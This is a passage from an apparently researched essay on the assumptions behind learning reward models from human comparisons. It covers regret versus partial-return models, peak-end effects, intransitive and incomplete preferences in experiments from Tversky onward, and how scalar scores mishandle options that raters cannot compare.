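A model that gives every choice a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced this to 0.62 and regret to 0.57, which is roughly like giving each recorded choice a probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. Regret fits the choices better, but neither rule predicts individual choices well. In a second test, which held the difference in partial return fixed at $1 or $2, raters still tended to prefer the route that did more to improve the van's prospects (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). Partial return can't explain this preference.

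The choice of model also affected how well a system learned to drive. With training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always produced near-optimal driving, though the regret model's was nearly always better on average. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, the partial-return model produced worse driving than random movement.

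People's values may still be additive despite these results. The researchers taught raters the rewards, so the study tests how people turn known rewards into choices. A rater who minimizes regret still wants the largest total for the whole trip, but she also counts the part of the trip that the clip leaves out. If two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and contain no chance events, regret and partial return rank them the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore simulates feedback on whole trajectories, although this makes it harder to work out which steps made one trajectory better than another.

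A sum can also mispredict preferences when the reward leaves out something people care about. In a smaller robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's return displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the movement in the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. Adding a penalty for clumsiness to the built-in reward might make the sum fit their choices well.

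### Teaching raters to add

Engineers can try to change how raters choose instead of changing the model to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They randomly assigned raters to a control group or to a group steered towards either partial return or regret. They then checked whether each steered group's choices fitted the intended rule better than the control group's.

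| What the researchers changed | Raters per group | Fit to partial return | Fit to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Better | Better |
| Taught raters to calculate it | 10 | Better | Better |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Better | No real change |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly better | No significant change |

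In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The significance tests compare individual choices instead of people, and the groups had only nine or ten raters, so the results may depend on a few unusual raters.

Raters can evidently learn to add up rewards, but they don't seem to do so by default. In the second game, regret fitted the choices of untrained raters better than partial return fitted the choices of raters trained in it. A good fit after such training is therefore weak evidence of how people judge clips on their own.

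A better fit did not always lead to a better reward model. When raters learned to calculate partial return and then judged clips from the same game, the partial-return model learned worse rewards from their choices than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because such choices may not determine the best behaviour. Training in regret helped the regret model in the same game, and both kinds of training helped when raters moved to the second game.

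### What raters expect to happen next

A rater who thinks about what follows a clip has to guess, and she may guess wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that raters compare the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the reward they expect afterwards:

bootstrapped return = r(1) + … + r(T) + V(last state).

V now stands for the rater's own estimate, whether or not it is correct.

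In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. Suppose the treasure is worth 10 points, each step costs 1, and the treasure is five steps to the right. In clip A the robot moves one step left, and in clip B it moves two steps right. A rater who thinks the left edge is a dead end expects six more steps after A and three more after B. She gives A a score of −1 + 4 = 3 and B a score of −2 + 7 = 5. Another rater thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she expects only two more steps after A. She gives A a score of −1 + 8 = 7 and still gives B 5.

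The two raters want the same thing, but the first chooses B and the second chooses A. Partial return is −1 for A and −2 for B, so it predicts that both will choose A. To an engineer who knows only the choices, the first rater seems to break the additive rule, and the two seem to disagree about what the robot should do.

The regret model infers the wrong reward if the second rater is mistaken about the grid. It assumes that she knows how the grid works, so it attributes her choice of A to a large reward somewhere on the left. A model based on bootstrapped return can attribute the same choice to a mistaken V. Similarly, a chess player may prefer sequences of moves that capture the queen only because she expects them to lead to a win. A system should learn that she values winning and believes capturing the queen helps.

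Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two main assumptions. A rater's preferences over complete futures must follow a sum of rewards, and she must compare clips by imagining how each would continue, using the same beliefs about the agent and its surroundings every time. The proof also requires that her long-run expectations not depend on where a clip ends. Some pair of r and V then reproduces her choices between clips, and in every pair that does, r ranks complete futures as she would. The theorem assumes additive goals, so it can't show that people have them, but it does show that additive goals can produce choices that partial return predicts incorrectly.

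Earlier data provide some evidence of such expectations. Marklund and Van Roy point out that the reward functions Christiano and colleagues learned from human comparisons already reflected anticipated rewards. *SP3O* (2026) similarly assumes that people watching a segment can extrapolate to later states and actions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to language models that reason in steps, where a reader may prefer an unfinished solution because she expects it to turn out well.

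According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most language-model training treats a whole answer as a single step, which largely removes the differences between these rules.

### Peaks, endings and duration

Raters may depart from a sum because of how they remember a sequence, as well as because they look ahead. *PREFAB* (2026) describes the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past experience mainly by its intensity at its most extreme point and at its end, and less by its overall average. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of an experience has little effect on these judgements.

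The best-known demonstration is *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). In one trial, 32 people held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

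If people judged the trials by a sum, the extra 30 seconds would need a positive score to explain why they prefer the longer trial, because the trials are otherwise identical. But few people would choose 30 seconds in that water over no immersion, so the score would also have to be negative. The difference vectors of these two choices cancel, so no additive score fits both. The peak-end rule, which averages the discomfort of the worst and final moments, does fit both. Suppose discomfort is 8 in each of the first two half-minutes and 6 in the last. The short trial then scores 8 and the long one 7, so people remember the long trial as less bad. A single half-minute at 6 is still worse than no immersion.

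It is less clear how much this matters for reward models. *PREFAB* notes that studies of the peak-end rule usually examine isolated experiences rather than continuous episodes with overlapping events. A person watching a robot also isn't in pain, and there is little to forget in a clip of one or two seconds. Duration neglect has no effect when the clips are equally long, as they usually are.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) nevertheless warns that people who watch clips may give too much weight to later moments and to the most intense ones, and that showing one clip after the other may add an order bias. The researchers therefore showed the clips side by side. This removes the order bias, but a rater may still remember the end of each clip best.

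### Learning a weight for each moment

Instead of assuming that every moment counts equally, a model can learn how much each one counts. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, score a clip as

w(1)r(1) + w(2)r(2) + … + w(T)r(T).

The reward r(t) depends on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight w(t) depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. The network's weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards. If the weights were equal and each reward depended only on the current state and action, the model would rank clips of equal length as a plain sum does.

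The researchers used the same human comparisons to train agents with three reward models. The first gave each step a reward based only on its state and action. The second let the reward depend on the history but weighted all steps equally, and the third was their own model. They also trained agents on the benchmarks' built-in rewards for comparison. The table gives average scores, with success rates in per cent for the robot arm.

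| Task | State and action only | History, equal weights | History, learned weights | Built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ant in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

In the maze, the weights rose sharply at moments such as a turn towards the goal or a fall onto the ant's back. A one-legged robot trained with the model also learned to do a double backflip from 300 comparisons. It failed to learn this with the model based only on state and action, because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has rotated.

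These gains don't prove that people weigh moments unequally. Kim and colleagues made the comparisons themselves and also judged the resulting behaviour. Their model also did well when a program chose the clip with the larger unweighted sum, so part of its advantage must come from something other than describing human judgement better. The equal-weight model used a different kind of network, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. After fitting the comparisons, the researchers trained the agent on the rewards r(t) without the weights, so the agent maximized an ordinary return built from history-dependent rewards.

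Comparing the people's choices with the program's gives more direct evidence. The two often disagreed about which clip was better, for example because the people noticed which way the ant was facing. On some of the easier tasks, the two equal-weight models did worse with human choices than with the program's. This shows that the people were not adding up the benchmark's rewards, though they may have been adding up different ones.

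### Goals with different time horizons

Even if each of a person's goals is additive, combining them may require rewards that depend on history. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with someone who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Each day of delay multiplies the value of play by a discount factor of 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. Work has the higher discount factor because its benefits last.

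Adding the two values gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working, and 3.18 for playing twice and then working. The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the values will be the same, so she will play again. If she keeps doing this, she will play forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Her priorities shift overnight. Let P and W be the play and work values of a plan that starts tomorrow, counted from tomorrow. Today she ranks such plans by 0.5P + 0.9W, but tomorrow she will rank them by P + W. If she works straight away, P is 0 and W is 3. If she plays once more first, P is 0.5 and W is 2.7. Working scores higher under today's formula (2.70 to 2.68), but playing first scores higher under tomorrow's (3.20 to 3.00). The two formulas are guaranteed to rank all possible plans the same way only if both goals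 have the same discount factor.

Pitis proves a general version. Suppose a person's combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, she is indifferent between two plans whenever each of her goals is, and she ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today and tomorrow. If the goals can have different discount factors, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent her combined preferences. Multiplying each goal's weight by its own discount factor after every step fixes this. After one day of play, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9, so she ranks the plans as she did the day before and gets to work.

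This result describes what consistent preferences require, and real procrastinators may not be consistent. Pitis also doubts that consistency is always desirable over long periods, because it lets a person's earliest priorities determine everything she does later. He suggests letting the influence of old priorities fade.

### When a richer state restores the sum

One could reply to all these examples that the state leaves something out. This reply is more convincing when a small addition to the state is enough to make a sum fit. If the sum fits only because every case has its own score, as with the diner's meals, the fit is poor evidence of additivity.

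For the person who works and plays, recording the number of days since the start, t, is enough. Each day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5^t and each day of work 0.3 × 0.9^t, and the plain sum of these rewards gives her original ranking. If the discount factors depend on what she does, Pitis needs one extra number per goal. For the double backflip, a count of the robot's rotations would be enough.

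The peak-end rule also becomes a sum if the state records the worst discomfort so far, m, and the current discomfort, x. We give each step the reward

−½ × (increase in m + increase in x),

with both numbers starting at 0. The increases add up to the final values of m and x, so the return is minus the average of the peak and the end. In the cold-water example, the three half-minutes have rewards of −8, 0 and +1. The last one is positive because the water feels less bad than before. On its own, the same half-minute would have a reward of −6, so the rewards also explain why nobody would choose it over no immersion.

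Choices based on regret don't even need a longer memory. If outcomes are certain, minus the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps of

r + V(next state) − V(current state).

For the robot that loses a point per step, this makes each step towards the goal worth 0 and each step away worth −2. An additive model with a separate score for each move from each position can therefore fit such choices perfectly, even though a model that only counts steps cannot.

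But these scores mix what the rater wants with what she expects. If someone moves the goal, a score of 0 for walking towards the old goal becomes wrong, even though a reward of −1 per step is still correct. If the rater misunderstood the grid, the scores also include her mistake. Adding detail to the state can make a sum fit her choices without making the fitted scores a good guide to her aims.

If a rater judges a clip differently depending on the clip beside it, no description of a single clip is enough. For example, she might notice a small difference in smoothness only when the two clips are otherwise alike. Like the person with the boxes of ornaments, she could then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and adding information to the state can't remove that cycle.

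## How often do human raters decline to rank or choose in circles?

Psychologists have looked for preference cycles since the 1950s, often by asking people to choose between gambles whose odds and prizes the experimenter controls. They have found some people who seem to choose in circles, but they still argue over how many of these cycles are real rather than the result of errors or changes of mind. More recently, economists have measured how often people decline to rank two options. Many people sometimes decline, but each does so rarely when the choices are simple.

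### Tversky's gambles and applicants

The best-known experiments on cycles are in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He started from a rule that seems reasonable but leads to cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, she picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, she picks the more experienced one. Suppose applicant A has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, B has 123 and four years, and C has 126 and two years. She prefers A to B and B to C because of their experience, but prefers C to A because their IQ scores differ by six points.

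To see whether people choose like this, Tversky used five gambles that paid either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the odds were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, but to choose e over a because e's odds were visibly better.

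Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. He mixed in unrelated gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money at the end of each session.

Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. The first student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. By Tversky's test, the violations were statistically significant for five students. One student explained that he chose the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When the experimenter asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he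 said he did not think so but was not sure.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky kept the 15 who tended to ignore small differences in intellectual ability but not large ones. He then gave each student five new applicants, spaced by the difference that student tended to ignore, and asked about every pair three times. The students' majority choices formed cycles in 31% of all triples, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences and random error. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and a few firmly denied that their choices could be intransitive.

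These numbers don't measure how common cycles are, because Tversky selected people who seemed likely to produce them and, in the second experiment, fitted the options to each person. He wanted to find out whether anyone would produce cycles reliably. Cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In another group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles. Only 6 met it when he doubled the gaps between the odds, and 8 when he reduced the gaps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10.

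### The dispute over the statistics

Iverson and Falmagne objected in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. Weak stochastic transitivity requires certain choice probabilities to lie on one side of 50%, and the usual chi-square distribution doesn't apply when the best-fitting probability is exactly 50%. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, only one of Tversky's violations remained significant with the correct distribution, but a Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion.

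Regenwetter and colleagues also doubted that a significant violation would prove much. The adviser who preferred a different meeting place on different days violated weak stochastic transitivity even though she had a transitive ranking every day. They therefore tested a condition that shifting transitive rankings always satisfy:

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

Suppose a person chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Each preference is absent at most 10% of the time, so she holds both at least 80% of the time. If her preferences are always transitive, she also prefers A to C at those times, so she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If she does so only 70% of the time, she violates the condition but still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. The adviser chose A over C 1/3 of the time, which is exactly the minimum the condition allows (2/3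 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3).

Tversky's first student narrowly violated several conditions of this kind. For example, he chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, so he should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or 6 times in 20, but he did so only 3 times. The test on all his choices together gave a p-value of 0.34, so a person whose rankings were always transitive but changed between choices could easily deviate this much by chance. Only one of the eight students deviated significantly.

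Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 18 unscreened students, who chose 20 times between every pair in each of three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, another gave every gamble the same average payout, and the third offered vouchers for goods such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, only two, both from the same student, showed choices that differed significantly from what someone shifting between transitive rankings could produce. When the researchers simulated 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of transitive rankings could produce, the test detected 77% of them.

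They also reanalysed 107 datasets that combined choices from many people. Only four deviated significantly, about as many as chance would produce. This is weaker evidence about individuals, because combining people's choices can hide one person's cycle.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak, but argued that a test based only on choice percentages can miss them. He compared hypothetical datasets in which someone judges the same three pairs in each of 100 rounds. The table shows how many rounds contain each combination of choices.

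| Choices within one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | 33 | 0 |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |

The first person's choices are transitive in every round, while the second person's form a cycle in every round. But both choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two thirds of the time each, so both satisfy the condition that Regenwetter and colleagues tested. We could tell them apart only from a round-by-round record, and nobody kept Tversky's data in that form.

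Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that every choice is independent of earlier ones. In the new experiment, 15 of the 18 students made less similar choices in rounds that were further apart, which suggests their preferences drifted over time. Another student, whose percentages had passed the test, chose C over B, D over C, E over D and B over E in 12 of 20 rounds. If the choices had been transitive and independent, the chance of this cycle appearing in at least 12 rounds would have been under 1%. But there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, so Birnbaum was not sure the cycle was real.

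### How errors imitate cycles

Even a person with a fixed transitive ranking will sometimes seem to choose in a circle. Suppose a rater ranks A above B and B above C, and has the same probability e of making a mistake on each pair. Her choices form a cycle if she gets only the pair A and C wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)². They also form a cycle if she gets the other two pairs wrong and this one right, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is

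e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

With a 10% error rate, she produces a cycle in 9% of triples. A rater who clicks at random produces one in 25%.

The number of cycles is therefore a poor measure of intransitivity. In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, the student with the two significant deviations produced 29 cycles in one set of 200 triples and 46 in the other. Another student produced 55 cycles in 200 triples, but could have made those choices by switching between transitive rankings.

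Researchers can estimate the error rate, e, by asking the same question twice in one session. If a person's preferences don't change, she contradicts herself only when she makes exactly one mistake, which has probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. This method doesn't assume transitive preferences, so researchers can use the estimated error rates to work out how many of the observed cycles are real.

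Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, asked people to choose twice between each pair of five gambles like Tversky's. In one condition, with 327 participants and prizes 100 times as large as Tversky's, 20–22% of people reversed their choice between neighbouring gambles, and 7–17% did so between gambles that were further apart. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% of participants had truly circular preferences among the three gambles analysed.

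When real cycles are this rare, most observed cycles are mistakes, and a cycle is strong evidence of a cyclic preference only if the same person repeats it. Suppose 1% of 10,000 raters have a real cycle over three options, the rest have transitive preferences, and everyone makes mistakes on 10% of choices. If each rater judges the three pairs once, about 73 of the 100 raters with a real cycle produce a cycle, but so do about 891 of the 9,900 transitive raters, so only one observed cycle in 13 is real. If the raters judge all three pairs again, about 53 of those with a real cycle and 66 of the others produce the same cycle both times. After a third round, about 39 of those with a real cycle and 5 of the others have produced the same cycle every time.

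### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Birnbaum suspected that a few of Tversky's students really had chosen in circles, but he doubted that they had followed the employer's rule. People who follow such a rule should ignore an attribute that two options share, but people in one experiment didn't. They chose between a gamble that paid $4.25 or $3.25 and one that paid $7.25 or $1.25. When both gambles had a 5% chance of paying the larger prize, 95% of people preferred the first, but only 7% did when that chance was 95%. Birnbaum suggested that cycles could instead arise when two discs with slightly different odds look the same, much as ornaments with slightly different colours looked the same to the person comparing the Christmas ornaments.

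Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles that could produce cycles for a different reason. In one example, each gamble has three equally likely payouts:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10, £10 or £10.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, and Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3. But Z pays more than X with probability 5/9, because it wins whenever it pays £27 or when it pays £5 and X pays £3. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore choose in a circle.

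The experiment had 100 participants, who made every choice in 11 such triples twice. Butler and Pogrebna concluded that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, although more of the cycles ran opposite to the direction they had designed the triples to produce. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) reports a reanalysis that allows for errors. In it, the predicted cycle accounts for about 11% of preference patterns and the opposite cycle for about 18%, though the evidence was statistically significant in only 4 of the 11 triples.

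These group results could mean that a few people always choose in circles or that many people sometimes do. Birnbaum therefore asked 22 people to answer each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cycles at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences changed between sessions. This evidence is better than Tversky's because repeating the questions let Birnbaum separate each person's errors from their changes of mind. But the gambles were designed to cause cycles, so we can't conclude that a third of people choose in circles when they compare ordinary options.

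Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's gambling experiment and found that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Their results support Tversky's description of the choices, but don't rule out that people had transitive rankings that shifted.

### Letting people decline to choose

Tversky's students had to pick one of the two gambles every time, so his experiments couldn't measure incomplete preferences. Researchers who want to measure them must also distinguish a person who can't compare two options from one who finds them equally good. One way is to add a small bonus to one option. Birnbaum describes someone who chooses a trip to Rome over one to Paris half the time. She would always take Rome with an extra dollar over Rome alone, but would still choose Rome with the dollar over Paris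 only half the time. If she had been indifferent between the cities, the dollar should have made her choose Rome.

Another way is to let people report indifference and indecision separately. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) did this in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. In their online experiment, more than 1,300 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. People could rank two gambles, say they were indifferent, or say they didn't know which they preferred.

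The researchers estimated each person's preferences from her rankings, leaving out the pairs she skipped. They then used the estimate to predict her choice in a question she had never seen, and paid her according to that predicted choice. This gave her a reason to rank the pairs she was sure about and skip those where a guess might mislead the researchers.

In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank a pair of gambles. People gave this response in only about 3% of all comparisons, and those who ever gave it did so in only about 7% of theirs. They tended to give it for gambles that were relatively far apart, and took longest over these pairs. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% of people gave it at least once.

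Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether people declined to rank options because they were unsure of the odds. Among those who said they were unsure, 43% declined to rank at least one pair, compared with 36% of those who said they were certain. About the same share declined when the researchers told people the exact odds. People therefore seem to decline mostly because they don't know how much risk they want to take.

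When the same people judged the pairs without the option to decline or report indifference, their choices violated transitivity far more often. About a third of these violations involved preferences they had reported as incomplete or indifferent when given the option. Forcing people to choose can therefore make incomplete preferences look cyclic.

In addition, 95% of people ranked at least one pair one way when they could decline and the other way when they had to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as indirect signs of incomplete preferences, but someone with complete preferences and a 10% error rate would have a 98% chance of reversing at least one answer if she judged 20 pairs twice. Better evidence is that people most often reversed their answers on the same pairs that others most often declined to rank.

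### Coin tosses and postponed decisions

Some experiments infer incomplete preferences from what people do instead of asking them directly. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered participants a choice between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. A participant won €15 if the ball drawn from the urn she chose matched the colour she had picked beforehand. She knew how many balls of each colour were in the first urn but not in the second. Over 21 questions, the first urn changed from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the second stayed the same. In each question, she could also say she was indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for her.

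A person who thinks the second urn gives her a 45% chance of winning should be indifferent in only one of the 21 questions, the one where the first urn also gives her a 45% chance. But if she can say only that the chance is between 30% and 60%, she may be unable to rank the urns in several questions. About half the participants used the random device more than once. When the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone used the device more than once, so careless answers don't explain the result.

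Someone with complete preferences who dislikes unknown odds might also like to randomize, because tossing a coin between the two urns makes her less dependent on the unknown one. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), concludes more narrowly that the choices of about half the participants are inconsistent with models that combine complete preferences with a further axiom about mixing gambles with sure outcomes. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) tried to separate the possible reasons and found evidence of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Many choices that conflicted with standard utility theory also conflicted with much more flexible models of complete preferences.

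People may also reveal that their preferences are incomplete by paying to postpone a decision. Someone who is indifferent loses nothing by picking either option now, so she has no reason to pay for a delay. Cettolin and Riedl describe an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which people postponed choices between gambles and sure amounts until a later session, even at a small cost. But they may simply have wanted to keep their options open.

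In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues required one group to choose among real goods and let another group defer at a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent, and a model with incomplete preferences explained that group's behaviour better than standard rational choice did. This agrees with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that forcing people to choose makes their answers less consistent.

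### What comparisons of AI outputs can reveal

Percentages from gambling experiments don't carry over directly to reward models. A gamble has a few clearly displayed attributes, while two chatbot answers may differ in accuracy, tone, length and many other ways. If complexity makes people less able to rank gambles, as Nielsen and Rigotti found, raters may also be unable to rank many pairs of answers. But complexity can also increase errors, so more disagreement or cycles wouldn't be enough to show that raters' preferences were incomplete or intransitive.

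Christiano et al. and the delivery study let raters say they couldn't judge a pair, but the comparisons left after removing these pairs don't show how often this happened. If the interface adds only a "tie" option to the two answers, the ties may include pairs that the rater found incomparable. If it offers only the two answers, the rater's doubt may appear later as a reversal, a disagreement with another rater or a cycle.

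Cycles are also hard to observe, because many reward-model datasets contain each answer only once and so have no triples of answers in which raters compared all three pairs. Reusing answers helps little if the pairs are random. For example, 1,000 answers to the same question form about 166 million triples, but 500 random comparisons cover only about 0.1% of the pairs. The expected number of fully compared triples is 166 million × 0.001³, or about 0.17.

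Even a complete triple provides little evidence about an individual's preferences if different people judged its three pairs. If a project assigns comparisons at random to 50 raters, the same person judges all three pairs in only one of every 2,500 complete triples. The public chatbot ranking that Sun and colleagues cite has about 200 comparisons for each pair of models, but a cycle among the models could arise because people disagreed or asked different questions.

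Asking raters to sort several answers into a list can't show whether they would choose in circles. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and four complete triples from one person, but these comparisons can't form a cycle because they all come from a single list. If the list doesn't allow ties or gaps, it also hides indifference and incomparability, so the comparisons look complete whatever the rater's preferences are.

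Researchers can get repeated judgements of every pair much more easily from a language model than from people. If the model chooses in circles, its judgements are intransitive, but that isn't evidence that people would choose in circles over the same answers. To test whether people do, the same person has to judge all three pairs, preferably twice in one session, with separate responses for "equally good" and "cannot compare". Judging each pair twice takes only six judgements per person for each triple, but the project then collects fewer comparisons of new answers.

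## What can a single score do with options a rater cannot compare?

An interface can let a rater answer "cannot compare", but a scalar reward model has no score with that meaning. Giving two answers equal scores treats them as equally good, which leads to wrong predictions when the rater can't compare them.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a minor burn. Answer X is accurate but curt, and answer Y is kind but vaguer. A rater prefers neither. Adding a useful detail to X gives a slightly better answer, X+. The rater prefers X+ to X but still can't rank X+ against Y.

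If she had been indifferent between X and Y, the extra detail would have made her prefer X+ to Y, just as an extra dollar would decide an indifferent traveller's choice between Rome and Paris. It did not, so she must find X and Y incomparable. No scores for X, Y and X+ can reproduce her judgements. If X and Y have equal scores, X+ scores higher than Y, although she does not prefer it to Y. If their scores differ, the model ranks X and Y, although she did not.

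The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's version of what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. A person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but a slight improvement to the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Duncan Luce published a similar argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

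*The small improvement argument* (2008) and Gustafsson (2013) both object that the argument doesn't rule out vagueness. It can be indeterminate whether X+ is better than Y, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. It may also be that one answer is better and the rater doesn't know enough to see it. Ruth Chang, who gave the argument its name, thinks that X and Y can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Whichever of these explains why the choice is hard, the rater gives the same responses, so a scalar model has the same difficulty reproducing them.

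### Forced choices, split labels and discarded pairs

If an interface forces a choice and raters click at random on the pairs they can't compare, the model learns to predict an even split, as it would for equally good answers. Raters may also fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer. If they do that in 80% of these pairs, the best-fitting score gap in favour of longer answers is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The model then rewards length, and you can't tell from the data whether the raters valued length or only chose because they had to.

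Some projects allow ties but still require a complete ranking. The annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, could mark two answers as "same". They then had to combine their judgements into one ranking of all the answers and resolve any contradictions, which removes gaps and cycles before training.

Christiano and colleagues gave clips that a rater judged equally good a half-half label, which counts as half a choice for each clip. The loss on such a pair is

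−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first clip. The loss is smallest (0.69) when p is 50%, so training pulls the two scores together.

This is the right result for a tie, but the wrong one for incomparable pairs that engineers label the same way. Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons for each pair among X, X+ and Y. The rater chose X+ over X 95 times, and all the comparisons with Y have half-half labels. The best-fitting scores are about 0.66 for X+, 0 for Y and −0.66 for X. With these scores, the model predicts that she will choose X+ over X only 79% of the time. It also predicts that she will choose X+ over Y 66% of the time, and Y over X equally often. The model understates the one preference she has and adds two she doesn't have. If she were forced to choose in the comparisons with Y and did so at random, the fit would be the same on average.

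Christiano and colleagues left out pairs of clips that raters could not compare. They told raters to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, they expected many "can't tell" responses because the pendulum would be off the screen. For Atari games, they asked raters to use the response only if they were truly confused. Many of the discarded pairs therefore probably reflect missing information rather than a conflict between things the rater values. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that practical systems discard such pairs without separating these two causes.

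Discarding a pair that the rater cannot compare places no constraint on its scores, but the model still scores both options. Suppose X has 8 points for accuracy and 2 for kindness, while Y has 5 and 6. The rater ranks two answers only when one is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one. Any positive weights then reproduce all her recorded choices. Weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for kindness put X ahead by 18 to 16, which gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. Weights of 1 and 2 put Y ahead by 17 to 12, which gives it a 99% chance. The learned weights depend on the pairs she did rank and on when training stops. A system trained on these scores will favour the higher-scoring answer, even though the rater declined to rank the two. Engineers can't detect the problem from the remaining data, because it doesn't show whether a missing pair was discarded or never presented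 to the rater.

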